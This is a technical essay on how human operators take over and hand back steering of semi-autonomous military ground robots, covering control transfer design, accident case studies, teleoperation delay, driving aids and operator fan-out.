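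A stick can also rest slightly off centre because it is worn or something is leaning on it. If full deflection turns the robot by 60 degrees a second and the stick sits 10% to the right, a robot moving at 4 m/s drifts more than 80 centimetres sideways in two seconds. Designers usually add a dead zone, a range of small deflections that have no effect. A larger dead zone cancels larger offsets but makes fine steering harder, so the station should also check the stick's resting position before each mission.

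There are several ways to match the joystick to a moving vehicle. The screen can show the vehicle's current speed and turn as a dot, and the operator moves the stick until a second dot covers it, which is accurate but slow. A motor can hold the stick in the position that matches the software's commands, so the operator starts from the right place, but this makes the controller heavier and more expensive. The station can also treat the stick's current position as a command to maintain the present speed and turn, then phase out that correction over about a second. During that time, moving the stick doesn't have quite its usual effect.

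Stopping the vehicle avoids most of this, because a stationary vehicle matches a centred stick. Stopping doesn't help with controls that stay where someone left them, such as a speed limiter, a gear switch or a lever.

A lever of this kind caused a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, to crash near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006. US Customs and Border Protection was using it for a night patrol, and it crashed within 100 yards of a house without injuring anyone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The case is relevant only to the matching step, because control went from one human console to another and obstacle recognition was not involved.

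The ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), each had a "condition lever". On the console controlling the aircraft, the lever's forward position let fuel into the engine and the middle position cut it off. On the other console, the lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle.

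The pilot's console froze, so he switched control to the camera console. He didn't consult the checklist, which required him to match the camera console's levers to those on his own console first. AIN's *UA accident investigation yields safety recommendations* (2007) reports that he told investigators he was in a hurry. The camera console took over with its lever in the middle position, and the engine stopped.

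He noticed that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. Engine data did not appear on the main display of the camera console, and the station used the same tone for every fault. He couldn't tell whether this console had frozen too. He sent the aircraft onto its preset lost-link route, but without engine power it sank until the radio signal could no longer reach it. Recorded data later showed that the second console was working. If he had recognised the problem quickly, he should have been able to restart the engine.

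The NTSB gave the probable cause as the missed checklist and the absence of a flight instructor who should have been in the station. It also criticised the design that gave one lever two functions. In July 2004, a switch between operating positions had cut off the fuel to a very similar aircraft operated by the US Coast Guard. Its engine stopped, but the crew restarted it. Two such events within two years suggest that the design was at least as much to blame as the pilot.

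A change proposed after the crash would block the transfer if the lever positions did not match. The NTSB could not assess it because it had not received the design details. The change would have prevented this crash, but on a ground robot with 2.9 seconds to spare, a blocked transfer could cause a collision. A better rule for such a robot may be to transfer the steering at once and keep every other setting unchanged until the operator moves its lever past the current value, as on some electronic music controllers. In the Predator, this rule would have kept the fuel on until the pilot pushed the lever forward and then pulled it back.

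### Moving the stick or pressing a button

The simplest way for an operator to take over is to move the stick. This takes no extra time, and people tend to grab the controls in an emergency anyway. However, a sleeve, a dropped tablet or a cable can also move the stick, and the software then stops steering when the operator didn't intend it to.

The station can ignore some accidental stick movements by accepting only large ones that last for a moment. If the stick has to stay displaced by a fifth of its range for 0.3 seconds, a quick knock has no effect, but a robot moving at 4 m/s travels another 1.2 metres before it responds. A tablet resting on the stick would still be accepted as input.

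A separate button prevents most accidental takeovers, but the operator has to find it. If that takes half a second, it uses up about a sixth of the 2.9 seconds. Some operators will also forget the button under stress and push the joystick before it has control. When the robot doesn't respond, they may blame the radio link and push harder, so the robot lurches once somebody presses the button.

A trigger under the index finger is a reasonable compromise between speed and protection against accidental takeover. The operator squeezes it while moving the stick, which takes almost no extra time, and a sleeve that catches on the stick can't also squeeze the trigger. If the operator lets go of the trigger, passes out or leaves the seat, the robot slows down and stops.

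How the operator takes control should depend on whether the vehicle is moving. If it is moving and has already sent a takeover request, moving the stick should be enough, because the movement is probably deliberate and time is short. If it has sent no request, pulling back on the stick could still brake immediately, but steering would also require the trigger. An unnecessary stop usually does less harm than an unnecessary turn, though not always when drones are overhead. A stopped vehicle should require a button press, because the operator has time to look at the controls and an accidental touch of the stick could drive the vehicle into the obstacle or into someone loading it.

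### Switching at once or blending

In an abrupt switch, the vehicle follows the software until a certain moment and the operator from then on. In a gradual blend, the operator's share grows over a second or two:

steering = (1 − share) × software's command + share × operator's command

During a blend, the operator's share of the steering command rises from 0 to 1. If the operator and the software steer roughly the same way, the vehicle changes smoothly from one to the other. But if the software steers left around a stump and the operator steers equally sharply right, the two commands cancel out when the share reaches one half, and the vehicle drives straight at the stump. A one-second blend at 4 m/s also covers 4 metres, during which the vehicle still partly follows software that may have caused the takeover.

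Gradually blending control from the software to the joystick suits a planned takeover where the software still works, such as on the approach to mapped vegetation. After a recognition failure, the software should stop influencing the steering at once. An abrupt switch is also enough for a stopped vehicle, because there is no motion to smooth out.

Control can switch abruptly to the joystick without causing a jolt. The robot can follow only the operator's commands and still limit how fast its speed and direction change, so that it doesn't throw a wounded passenger about or tip over on a slope. This limit has to allow full braking.

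Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, distinguish switching control between the operator and the software from continuously mixing their commands, which they call shared control. They cite Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people perform worse with a shared-control program, and like it less, when it acts forcefully and is wrong. A program is quite likely to be wrong when its obstacle recognition is failing.

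### Keeping to one source of commands

Two sources can end up commanding the same vehicle. The planning software may keep sending commands after the takeover because nobody programmed it to stop. A second crew member may pick up a controller, or an old command may arrive late over a poor link. If the vehicle obeys whichever command arrived last, and two sources each send ten a second, it alternates between them and weaves.

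A small program can prevent this by numbering each period of control. Suppose one operator's commands are marked 7. When a colleague takes over, the vehicle issues number 8 and carries out only commands marked 8. A command from the first operator that arrives half a second late is still marked 7, so it has no effect. The program has to run on the vehicle because two stations that have lost contact with each other could both show their operators as in control.

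A command can also reach the wrong vehicle. An operator may have Robot 2's video on the main screen while the joystick is still connected to Robot 3. If moving the stick is enough to take over any robot, Robot 3 swerves on another screen while the operator sees no change on the main one and pushes harder. The operator could easily mistake the first second without a response for link delay. If each robot requires its own transfer, Robot 3 keeps following its software. For crews with several vehicles, moving the stick should be enough to take control only when the robot has a request pending and is on the main screen.

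### Knowing who is steering

Even a correct transfer can leave the operator confused about the robot's mode. An operator may nudge the stick and take over without noticing, then look up to search for drones. If a centred stick means "stop", the robot halts and the mistake soon becomes obvious, but if the robot holds its last speed, it drives on with nobody steering. Conversely, the operator may think they are steering around a hole while the software is still in control. The robot may even turn the right way for a moment, because the software is avoiding the same hole.

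A group at the Technical University of Darmstadt developed Hector UI, a well-documented control interface for rescue robots, and used it in several robot competitions. Fabian and von Stryk (2025) describe its three levels of control. In supervisory control, the robot carries out a mission while the operator watches. In high-level control, the operator orders single actions, such as driving to a point. In direct control, the operator drives with a gamepad.

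The gamepad has one layout for driving and another for the robot's arm. A reverse mode, marked with an "R" on the screen, swaps forward and backward. If someone left it on before an urgent takeover, the operator would push the stick forward and the robot would back away from the obstacle, possibly into another one behind it. The station should probably turn off reverse mode at every transfer of control.

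The whole interface changes colour with the mode: blue for autonomous, orange for direct driving, reddish orange for the arm and bluish green for a safe mode. Each camera view also shows its frame rate and delay, so an operator can tell when a picture is out of date.

Fabian and von Stryk report that the robot still bumped into things on several occasions because the operator thought the gamepad was controlling the arm when it was in driving mode. The screen already showed the gamepad's mode, and the team responded by giving the arm its own operating mode and colour. They did not measure whether this reduced errors, so the change is sensible but unproven. The colours might be hard to distinguish in a dugout under red light, where a written label or a different feel in the controller would be safer.

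The supervisory level also limits takeovers because the operator can pause a mission at any time, but has to halt it before changing the robot's behaviour in ways the mission doesn't allow for. That is reasonable for a slow robot in a damaged building, but the operator of a robot approaching a crater at 4 m/s needs a way to switch straight to direct control.

### Who may start a switch

An operator must be able to take over at any time, because nobody else can respond to a silent failure. It is harder to decide when software or another person may change who is in control. Two accidents during US Navy tests in 2025 show the danger of changing control unintentionally.

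On 23 June, support boats were towing unmanned boats out of a harbour in California when one of the unmanned boats accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The captain fell into the water and was rescued. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*) that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the unmanned boat's engine, but did not answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

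According to a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), someone on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that removed the lock on the self-driving mode. The mode then came on, and its rules required the boat to stay 80 metres away from everything else, including the boat it was tied to. The captain of the towing boat had no way to take control. Afterwards, the boats got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their mode. It is unclear from the passage why the self-driving mode started once the lock was off.

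In July, an unmanned boat stalled during another test. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat ran into the stalled one and jumped over its deck. A Reuters report, reprinted in Dawn as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), cites an unnamed person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside suppliers' self-driving software.

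The June accident was not an obstacle-recognition failure, and none of these accounts attributes the July collision to one. But the captain was in much the same position as a soldier who is loading a robot when it starts to move. That soldier needs a switch on the robot itself that cuts the motors without using the radio. The on-screen emergency stop in *Hector UI* would not be enough, because Fabian and von Stryk warn that it depends on the ordinary network and recommend it only for non-critical situations.

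### The Birmingham experiments

Researchers at the University of Birmingham tested whether it helps to let people or software switch between manual and autonomous control during a drive. The British Ministry of Defence funded the work, though the robots were small indoor machines. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had 23 people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. Twice on each run, noise disrupted the laser scanner, so the robot became worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. At two other points, participants had to compare pictures of rotated objects, and they were told to give this task priority.

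Each person did one run by joystick, one in which they clicked on destinations and the software drove, and one in which they could switch between the two with a button.

For their 2019 paper, Chiou and colleagues added a program that could also switch control. It compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that a planner would expect on a clear path. It then smooths the difference, so that a brief delay doesn't count for much:

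smoothed error now = 0.06 × present error + 0.94 × smoothed error before

The present error in this system is at most 0.1 m/s. If the robot stops completely, the smoothed error rises from 0 to 0.07 m/s after 20 updates. The first version of the program switched control at that level, regardless of who was steering, and a pilot test showed that it switched far too often. The final version uses graded categories of error and does not switch control while the robot is reversing, since whoever is steering is then probably trying to get it out of a difficult position.

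Sixteen of the original participants returned to the simulation about seven months later. In another experiment, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part before, drove a real robot through offices to find toy victims and hazard signs.

| Experiment | Who could switch | Time | Collisions per run | Workload out of 100 | Switches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 23 people | Nobody, joystick only | 430 s | 2.4 | 48 | – |
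| | Nobody, software drives | 484 s | 0.6 | 35 | – |
| | Operator | 414 s | 0.6 | 41 | not given |
| Simulation, 16 people | Operator (earlier runs) | 419 s | 0.6 | 44 | 10.4 |
| | Operator or program | 374 s | 0.4 | 33 | 13.6 |
| | Program only | 392 s | 0.8 | 29 | 3.1 |
| Real robot, 12 people | Nobody, joystick only | 366 s | 0.3 | 39 | – |
| | Operator | 328 s | 0.1 | 26 | 9.1 |
| | Operator or program | 350 s | 0.1 | 30 | 15.1 |

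When operators in the 2016 simulation could switch between the software and the joystick, they were slightly faster than with the joystick alone and had about a quarter as many collisions. Most of the joystick-only collisions happened while people were comparing pictures. With the real robot, operators who could switch were about 10% faster than with the joystick, and the number of collisions did not differ significantly.

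The robot took up some of the participants' attention even when they could leave it alone. In 2016, they needed 33 seconds for a set of pictures with no robot to look after, and 39 to 42 seconds with one, whether they or the software steered it. A waiting robot may similarly slow an operator who is watching the sky for drones.

The results for the switching program are less clear. In the simulation, people were 11% faster when either they or the program could switch control than when only they could. But the runs with the program came seven months after the same people's runs without it, so some of the improvement probably came from practice. In those later runs, the program made on average only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches, and for four of the 16 people it made none.

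On the real robot, letting both the operator and the program switch control was not significantly better than using the joystick alone or letting only the operator switch. Chiou and colleagues attribute this mainly to a "conflict for control". Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or struggled to get past a box that was missing from the map. The program treated this as poor progress and gave control to the software, and the operators took it back. The program had to wait a couple of seconds after each switch before switching again, but this did not prevent the conflict.

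The switch counts fit this explanation. The program made 3.4 of the 15.1 switches per run, leaving 11.7 by the operators, 2.6 more than when only they could switch. Runs with more switches by the program also took longer, although this may be partly because struggling operators triggered it more often.

These experiments are among the closest to a real recognition failure, because sensor noise made the software perform worse while a person could take over. But the simulated robot's top speed was 0.4 m/s, a tenth of the speed in the running example, so a late switch did little harm. Most participants in 2019 were students, and all had trained until they could drive the course. They switched control with a button, so the results don't show whether moving the stick would have been quicker.

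The conflict for control would probably be worse on the front line. An operator who drives around a crater has to leave the planned route and slow down, which the Birmingham program counts as poor performance. If the program then switches the steering to software that failed to recognise the crater, the robot may turn back towards it.

It therefore seems safest to let the vehicle's software slow down, stop and request a takeover whenever it needs to, but not take the steering from someone who is actively driving. If the operator lets go of the trigger or the link fails, the vehicle should begin its holding behaviour rather than resume its route, since the failure that led to the takeover may still be there.

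## Driving over a radio link and giving control back

After the transfer, the operator drives with a joystick and has to judge the ground from video that has a narrow field of view, no depth and a slight delay. The safe driving speed depends largely on the link delay. Several aids make driving easier, but some use the same sensors or software whose failure caused the takeover.

### What the video leaves out

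*Human-Robot Interface*, a 2006 review by Chen, Haas and colleagues for the US Army Research Laboratory, reports that a camera's narrow view makes remote drivers worse at judging their speed, the time left before a collision and the start of a sharp bend. A wide-angle lens shows more but squeezes the scene, which loses detail and makes the vehicle seem faster than it is. Drivers usually slow down in response, which probably does no harm on bad ground.

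Depth is hard to judge because a low camera views the ground at a shallow angle. If the camera is half a metre above level ground and its 720-row image covers 45 degrees, the stretch between 5 and 10 metres ahead fills little more than 40 rows. A hole there appears as a thin dark line, much like a shadow. Two cameras side by side can restore some depth perception. In one experiment in the review, drivers with stereo video hit fewer obstacles, but stereo displays can make people feel sick.

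Remote operators can't feel the vehicle lean, so some operators at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States did not realise their vehicle was on a slope until it rolled over.

When the link weakens, the vehicle has to send less video, with fewer frames, fewer pixels or fewer shades. It should probably cut frames first, because small holes disappear from the picture when it has fewer pixels. One study in the review found no loss in driving performance when the rate fell from 30 frames a second to 7.5, and another recommended at least eight. A lower frame rate does add a little delay. At eight frames a second, the picture can be an extra eighth of a second old, and a robot at 4 m/s travels half a metre in that time.

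### How delay limits speed

The link in the running example has a delay of 0.3 seconds each way, so the robot travels 2.4 metres at 4 m/s before the operator sees the effect of a command, but only 0.6 metres at 1 m/s.

Suppose the robot is turning at 30 degrees a second, and the operator centres the stick when the video shows the right heading. The robot has by then turned 9 degrees further than the video shows, and it turns another 9 before the command arrives. The operator then has to correct an 18-degree error and may overshoot the other way. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) describes the same kind of overcorrection in people who control robot arms. Short turns with a pause after each one reduce the problem, but they take time.

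On a narrow track, the main danger is drifting off the side before a correction takes effect:

sideways drift = speed × sin(heading error) × (round-trip delay + correction time)

If the robot points 10 degrees off the track and the operator needs 0.5 seconds to correct it, the robot drifts 76 centimetres at 4 m/s. With half a metre to spare on each side, it can safely drive at most 2.6 m/s.

The operator also has to be able to stop for a hole that appears in the video. The earlier time-budget formula applies here, with a shorter response time because the operator is already driving. The table assumes a response time of one second, a hole that becomes recognisable at 8 metres, and the usual braking of 2 m/s².

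| Round-trip delay | Distance covered at 4 m/s before the effect is visible | Top speed on the narrow track | Top speed for stopping in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 1.2 m | 3.6 m/s | 3.6 m/s |
| 0.6 s | 2.4 m | 2.6 m/s | 3.3 m/s |
| 1.0 s | 4.0 m | 1.9 m/s | 2.9 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 6.0 m | 1.4 m/s | 2.5 m/s |

On a narrow track, steering limits the robot's speed more than stopping does once the delay is long enough. On open ground, only stopping matters. The control station could measure the delay continuously and show the current speed limit next to the robot's speed.

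Experiments suggest that people have trouble even with delays shorter than 0.6 seconds. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten people drive a simulated robot along a route by joystick, with commands delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds in steps of 100. Driving first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain signals associated with mental effort changed at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds.

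The researchers suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, partly because drivers were not significantly slower at 500 milliseconds than at 400. This is weak evidence that the effect levels off, because with only ten drivers, the results are also compatible with a further drop in speed as large as the one between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

According to Chen, Haas and colleagues, people tend to stop steering continuously when the delay exceeds about one second. They make a small movement, wait to see the result, and make the next one. This is safe for the robot's tracks, but it is slow and the robot often stops briefly in the open.

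A varying delay is harder to handle than a steady one. An operator can get used to centring the stick a little early, but can't judge how early if the delay jumps between 0.3 and 1 second. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work showing that remote driving tolerates small, stable delays better than highly variable ones. The control station can even out the video delay by holding back frames that arrive early, so that each one appears, for example, 0.5 seconds after the camera took it. This increases the average delay, but the operator can learn to allow for it. Brake commands should never be held back in this way.

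To set any of these limits, a unit has to measure the whole delay. A network test leaves out the time taken by the camera, video compression, screen and motors. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) therefore distinguishes the delay in visual feedback from the delay between a command and the resulting movement. It also identifies variation in mobile-network delay as a key obstacle to remote driving, particularly when the vehicle is moving.

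### Aids that work without obstacle recognition

A predicted-path overlay draws lines on the video to show where the robot's tracks will go if the operator keeps the stick still. The station calculates the lines from the robot's speed and turn rate, the stick position and the delay. It could also mark the nearest point where a new command can take effect, which is 1.2 metres ahead at 2 m/s with a round trip of 0.6 seconds. The operator then steers this mark instead of the robot's outdated position in the video. The lines become wrong when the tracks slip, but the station can draw them without recognising any obstacles.

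In an experiment that Chen, Haas and colleagues cite, people with a predictive display finished a navigation task 17% faster and had a fifth as many collisions. The display also showed distances to surrounding objects from a viewpoint behind the robot, so the prediction may explain only part of the improvement. After a sensor failure, the distances would also be less reliable than the prediction.

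Some newer systems generate a whole picture of what the camera should be seeing now. *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026) points out that developers have typically built them for structured environments and have not tested how accurate their predictions are over time in remote driving. A generated picture of a battlefield track could show smooth ground where there is a crater. Lines drawn over a real but slightly old picture are safer because the operator still sees what the camera recorded.

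A tilt display, such as an artificial horizon, shows how far the robot leans and needs only a tilt sensor. According to Chen, Haas and colleagues, operators with such a display chose flatter, more direct routes and finished sooner, at least on confusing terrain with few other clues to the slope.

A view from outside the robot helps most where the front camera is weakest. For example, a drone can show a ditch behind a crest and how much room there is beside the tracks. But the operator then has to match two pictures taken from different angles, and the experiment with conflicting views showed that the drone's picture must be labelled with its age. If the video fails, a map with the robot's recorded route shows the way back.

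Operators also need to know where the link will get better or worse. Parasuraman, Caccamo and colleagues (2017), in *A New UGV Teleoperation Interface for Improved Awareness of Network Connectivity*, put four receivers with directional antennas on the corners of a small robot and compared their signal strengths. A coloured border round the video is green on the side where the signal is stronger and red where it is weaker. An operator driving round a hole can see which side is less likely to break the link.

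In eight indoor test drives, the border was right 78% of the time about whether the signal would rise or fall. In a search experiment, people with the border found more objects and aborted fewer missions because of connection problems than people with a standard display. Jamming would probably make the border less useful, because a jammer can drown out a signal that is still strong. At the front, the border would work better if its colour reflected lost data and delay as well as signal strength.

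The vehicle can also take over some of the fine control. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles*, Ding and Eskandarian (2026) built an onboard controller that corrects for slopes, wind and other disturbances that a remote driver can't feel. It compares the vehicle's movement with what the operator commanded and learns the correction while driving. In a simulation at 15 km/h, close to the speed in the running example, a sudden slope and wind changed the speed by up to 1.3 km/h, and the controller restored it within 6.5 seconds. With a simpler standard controller, the speed changed by 2.7 km/h and took 27.5 seconds to recover.

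The controller also coped with command delays of up to 500 milliseconds. A program stood in for the operator in these simulations, although Ding and Eskandarian also tried the system on a one-tenth-scale vehicle over a 4G network. Its performance on tracks that slip in mud is still unknown. But this kind of help suits a takeover because it follows the operator's command and doesn't rely on obstacle recognition.

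### Aids that can work against the operator

Other aids do judge the ground, and these can fail together with the obstacle-recognition model. Clearpath Robotics' *Assisted Teleoperation*, a manual page for two of the company's ground robots, describes a typical one. It uses laser data to slow the robot near an obstacle and stops it if the operator keeps driving forward. According to the manual, the aid works less well in rain, snow and tall grass, and can't prevent collisions with obstacles in a blind spot.

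Suppose a robot has stopped and requested a takeover because its laser marks tall grass as solid. The operator sees that the grass is harmless and pushes the stick forward, but assisted teleop uses the same laser data and keeps the robot stopped. The manual warns that a robot too close to an obstacle "cannot be driven while assisted teleop is enabled". The operator can override assisted teleop by holding a button on the gamepad.

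In shared control, the software changes the steering as well as slowing the vehicle. *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) notes that several earlier methods of blending commands did not account for link delay. A University of Michigan project with US Army partners did account for it, running several experiments on delay and one with 20 people on how delay interacts with shared control, according to the Automotive Research Center's *Teleoperation with Semi-Autonomous Behaviors and Latency*.

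Participants searched a simulated area full of obstacles by driving a robot with a gamepad. The total delay was 400 or 800 milliseconds. With shared control, software on the robot predicted where the operator's command would lead over the next 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and followed the command as closely as it could without a predicted collision. Shared control reduced collisions at both delays. People also explored more ground with it, but the gain was small at 400 milliseconds and much larger at 800. Looking one second ahead prevented more collisions than looking half a second ahead, and looking 1.5 seconds ahead added little.

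In a second experiment with 20 people, the researchers moved the shared-control software from the robot to the operator's station. The predicted path on the screen then responded immediately, but the software had to work with old information about the robot and the obstacles. Participants explored less and hit more obstacles. Shared-control software should therefore run on the vehicle, where it has current data.

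These results support shared control over a slow link while obstacle detection works. The simulated robot could sense every obstacle within 4 metres in its field of view. A robot whose recognition has failed could not, and the same software might steer it away from a harmless bush and into an undetected trench.

In *Haptic Shared Control in Deep Sea Mining*, Wang (2014) tested something closer to that situation at Delft University of Technology. Haptic shared control uses motors in the joystick to push the operator's hand towards the software's recommended steering. Twelve students drove a simulated 16-tonne seabed crawler with a top speed of 1 m/s along a planned path. During each run, 12 ditches appeared on or near the path, about seven seconds ahead of the crawler. The guidance software had no information about the ditches, so it kept pulling towards the path while the driver tried to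 steer round them.

Between ditches, people typically stayed closer to the path with haptic guidance, at 35 centimetres compared with 45 centimetres in manual driving. At the ditches, they hit 25.7% of them with haptic guidance, 14.6% in manual driving and 18.8% when they supervised software and intervened. These differences in hits were not statistically significant, and the simulator caused part of the gap. It showed each ditch a fixed time ahead, and people drove more slowly with haptic guidance, so they were closer to the ditch when they first saw it.

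That is probably only part of the explanation. In nine collisions with haptic guidance and one in manual driving, the driver reacted too late for any steering to help. Excluding those leaves 29 collisions with haptic guidance and 20 in manual driving, though the shorter distance may also have made these harder to avoid. Drivers had to use more force to steer against the mistaken guidance, and Wang thinks this may have made some of them hesitate. The thesis suggests weakening or switching off the guidance when the driver resists it.

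*Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment*, by Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, describes a 2008 US Army experiment with a real four-wheeled robot. From another moving vehicle, 13 soldiers directed the robot over a 3.3-kilometre desert course at up to 16 km/h. The robot's laser could detect the barrels on the course, but the traffic cones were too low for it, so only the soldier could avoid the cones.

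In one condition, soldiers intervened by moving a target point 20 to 60 metres ahead of the robot, and the software chose the path to it. They complained of "fighting the bot". On the obstacles, the robot strayed an average of 2.25 metres from an expert's route, compared with 1.21 metres when soldiers steered it directly. People in the second Michigan experiment also did worse when they steered a target point than when they controlled speed and turning. The soldiers had only half a day of training, so practice might narrow the gap. But an operator who takes over because the software can't see a cone needs direct steering, because with a target point the same software still chooses the path.

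The table shows which aids can reasonably stay on after obstacle recognition fails.

| Aid | What it depends on | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-path lines | Speed, turn rate, delay | Stay on |
| Tilt and link displays | Tilt sensor, radio receivers | Stay on |
| Drone view or map | Another vehicle, earlier recording | Stay on, with the age shown |
| Correction for slopes and wind | The robot's own movement | Stays on |
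| Speed limit based on delay | Measured delay | Stays on, but the operator can exceed it |
| Slowing or stopping for obstacles | Laser, camera or recognition model | Only warns, unless its sensor and software are independent of the failure |
| Steering round obstacles | Laser, camera or recognition model | Off |
| Pull towards the planned route | Route planned before the failure | Off |

The vehicle can make most of these changes by itself when it sends the takeover request, because its monitor identifies which sensor may be unreliable. For example, a laser-based automatic stop can stay on if the only problem is mud on the camera. The screen should list the aids that are off, so that the operator doesn't rely on an automatic stop that is disabled.

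After a silent failure, the obstacle-based aids are still on because no takeover request has switched them off. The operator therefore needs one thumb button that suspends all of them while held, since a switch that stays off is easier to forget. Braking should work whatever the aids recommend. The same button should also let the operator exceed the speed limit, because a robot under attack may be safer at 4 m/s in a ditch-lined lane than at 2 m/s.

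### What manual driving costs in attention

While driving, the operator can hardly watch for anything else. The Army experiment gives some idea of the cost.

| | Joystick throughout | Software, with joystick when needed | Software, with target point when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the course | 1,004 s | 1,426 s | 1,471 s |
| Time the soldier was steering | 100% | 53% | 56% |
| Time per obstacle | 20 s | 26 s | 31 s |
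| Of which standing still | 0.02 s | 2.8 s | 0.7 s |

The software freed the soldiers from steering for almost half the time, but the trip took seven minutes longer, partly because they had to stop the robot to switch to the joystick. They asked for a way to switch while it was moving. Obstacles were much more frequent than on most real routes, so the software would usually free more of the soldiers' time.

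All 13 soldiers said they would use the self-driving mode in the field, because it would let them look for roadside bombs and do other work. They did not think one person could do those things adequately while driving by joystick. This fits the military need for security scanning, which means watching the surroundings for threats while on the move.

About once a minute, the soldiers heard a question over their headphones about, for example, the robot's heading or how long it would take to reach a certain area. Their answers were no less accurate when they drove by joystick. But the experiment did not measure scanning directly, and the questions covered things a driver has to keep track of anyway, so the result does not show that a driver would also notice a drone.

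Chen and Terrence's gunnery experiment is better evidence on that point. People found about 18% fewer of the hostile figures around their own vehicle when they drove the robot by joystick than when they watched its video, whichever aid they had. The longer they drive, the more they are likely to miss. At 2 m/s, the 1.4 kilometres that the Lava regiment's operator drove by hand would take almost 12 minutes. Unless a second crew member can watch for drones during that time, the operator has a good reason to return control as soon as the software can drive again.

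### When to give control back

Returning control too early puts the vehicle back in the hands of software that has just failed. A reasonable hand-back would require all of the following:

1. The robot has passed the place where recognition failed, or the operator has identified the warning as false.
2. The monitor's doubt has stayed below its lower threshold for at least 10 metres of driving.
3. The robot is close to a route that the software can follow, and the screen shows the path the software intends to take.
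4. The operator presses a button to confirm.
5. The robot reports that the software is steering, and drives at about 1 m/s for the first few seconds.

The second condition uses distance because a stationary robot's camera records the same ground in every frame, so ten normal readings in a row are little more evidence than one. If the monitor never flagged the failure, meeting this condition is no evidence that the software has recovered. The operator then has to decide from the video and the intended path, and should keep watching until the software has handled a few bends or obstacles correctly.

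Showing the path before the operator confirms is worth the extra second or two. If the path leads back towards the crater the operator has just avoided, they can keep driving manually. Confirmation also prevents the conflict over control seen in the Birmingham experiments.

The Delft simulator used a hysteresis band, like the one proposed for warnings, to prevent repeated switching. Drivers took control from the software by pulling either handle back below the setting for 0.6 m/s. The software resumed only when the crawler was within 0.6 metres of its path and both handles were above the setting for 0.9 m/s. On a battlefield, though, an operator might push the controls fully forward to escape a drone and unintentionally hand the steering back to the software. Using a separate button to hand back control avoids this.

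Even with a button, patchy ground can cause many short takeovers. In 200 metres of brush where each thicket is followed by 15 metres of clear track, the robot would meet the 10-metre condition in every gap, signal that it can drive, and soon need another takeover. The software could double the required distance after a second takeover within 50 metres. The robot would then not find the 20 clear metres it needed until the brush ended, so the operator would drive the rest of the brush without interruption. These limits should apply to hand-back, not to takeovers.

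When the link weakens, the operator may be tempted to hand back control just before the video disappears. That makes sense if the software has already met the conditions for taking over. If it hasn't, the robot should wait where the link still works, or go back to where it did, while the operator looks for another way round.

### Recording the place for later vehicles

The next vehicle on the same road is likely to meet the same problem. After each takeover, the station should store the position and time, a few seconds of sensor data, the monitor's reading, the path the operator drove and the cause. The operator could enter the cause by pressing one button, with options such as hole, vegetation, water, dirty lens or false alarm. A later vehicle can then slow down and call its operator before it reaches the place, just as it could with a map of known vegetation.

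The cause determines how the crew should use the record. A trench stays in place, so every vehicle needs the warning. Mud on one robot's lens gives no information about the road. Dust or low sun may matter only at certain times of day. After a false alarm over a particular bush, the next operator could approve the passage in advance, but only if a fresh picture shows that nothing has changed. Shelling can change the route overnight, so each record needs an expiry time. Operators can still use an expired record as a reason to check the spot, but not as a reason to drive on.

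Without GPS, the recorded position may be wrong by tens of metres, so the warning should cover a stretch of road instead of a point. The enemy can also exploit the operator's path by mining a detour that every robot follows. The station should therefore keep the full record, and each robot should carry only what it needs for that night's route, in a form the enemy can't read if they capture the vehicle.

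## One operator or a small crew with many vehicles

While an operator is steering one robot past a crater, a second robot that requests a takeover has to wait, usually standing still in the open. The number of vehicles one person can look after therefore depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each takeover lasts, and whether several tend to need help at once.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can keep working effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly the time the operator needs to get the robot going again.

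fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort

The sum in brackets is the robot's activity time, so the formula is activity time divided by interaction time, the terms Olsen and Wood use in *Fan-out*. Suppose each robot drives itself for 20 minutes on average and then needs the operator for 2 minutes. The fan-out is 22 ÷ 2 = 11, because ten other robots can drive themselves while the operator helps one.

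A high fan-out isn't always useful. At half speed, the robots meet obstacles half as often and the fan-out rises to 21, but those 21 robots deliver no more cargo than 11 at full speed. Olsen and Goodrich make a similar point about slow robots and list several reasons real teams fall short of the formula: robots get in each other's way, the work may run out, and the operator has to remember what each robot was doing. Users who don't trust a robot also step in before it needs them.

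The formula also assumes that each request arrives just as the operator becomes free. In 2008, Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

fan-out = self-driving time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

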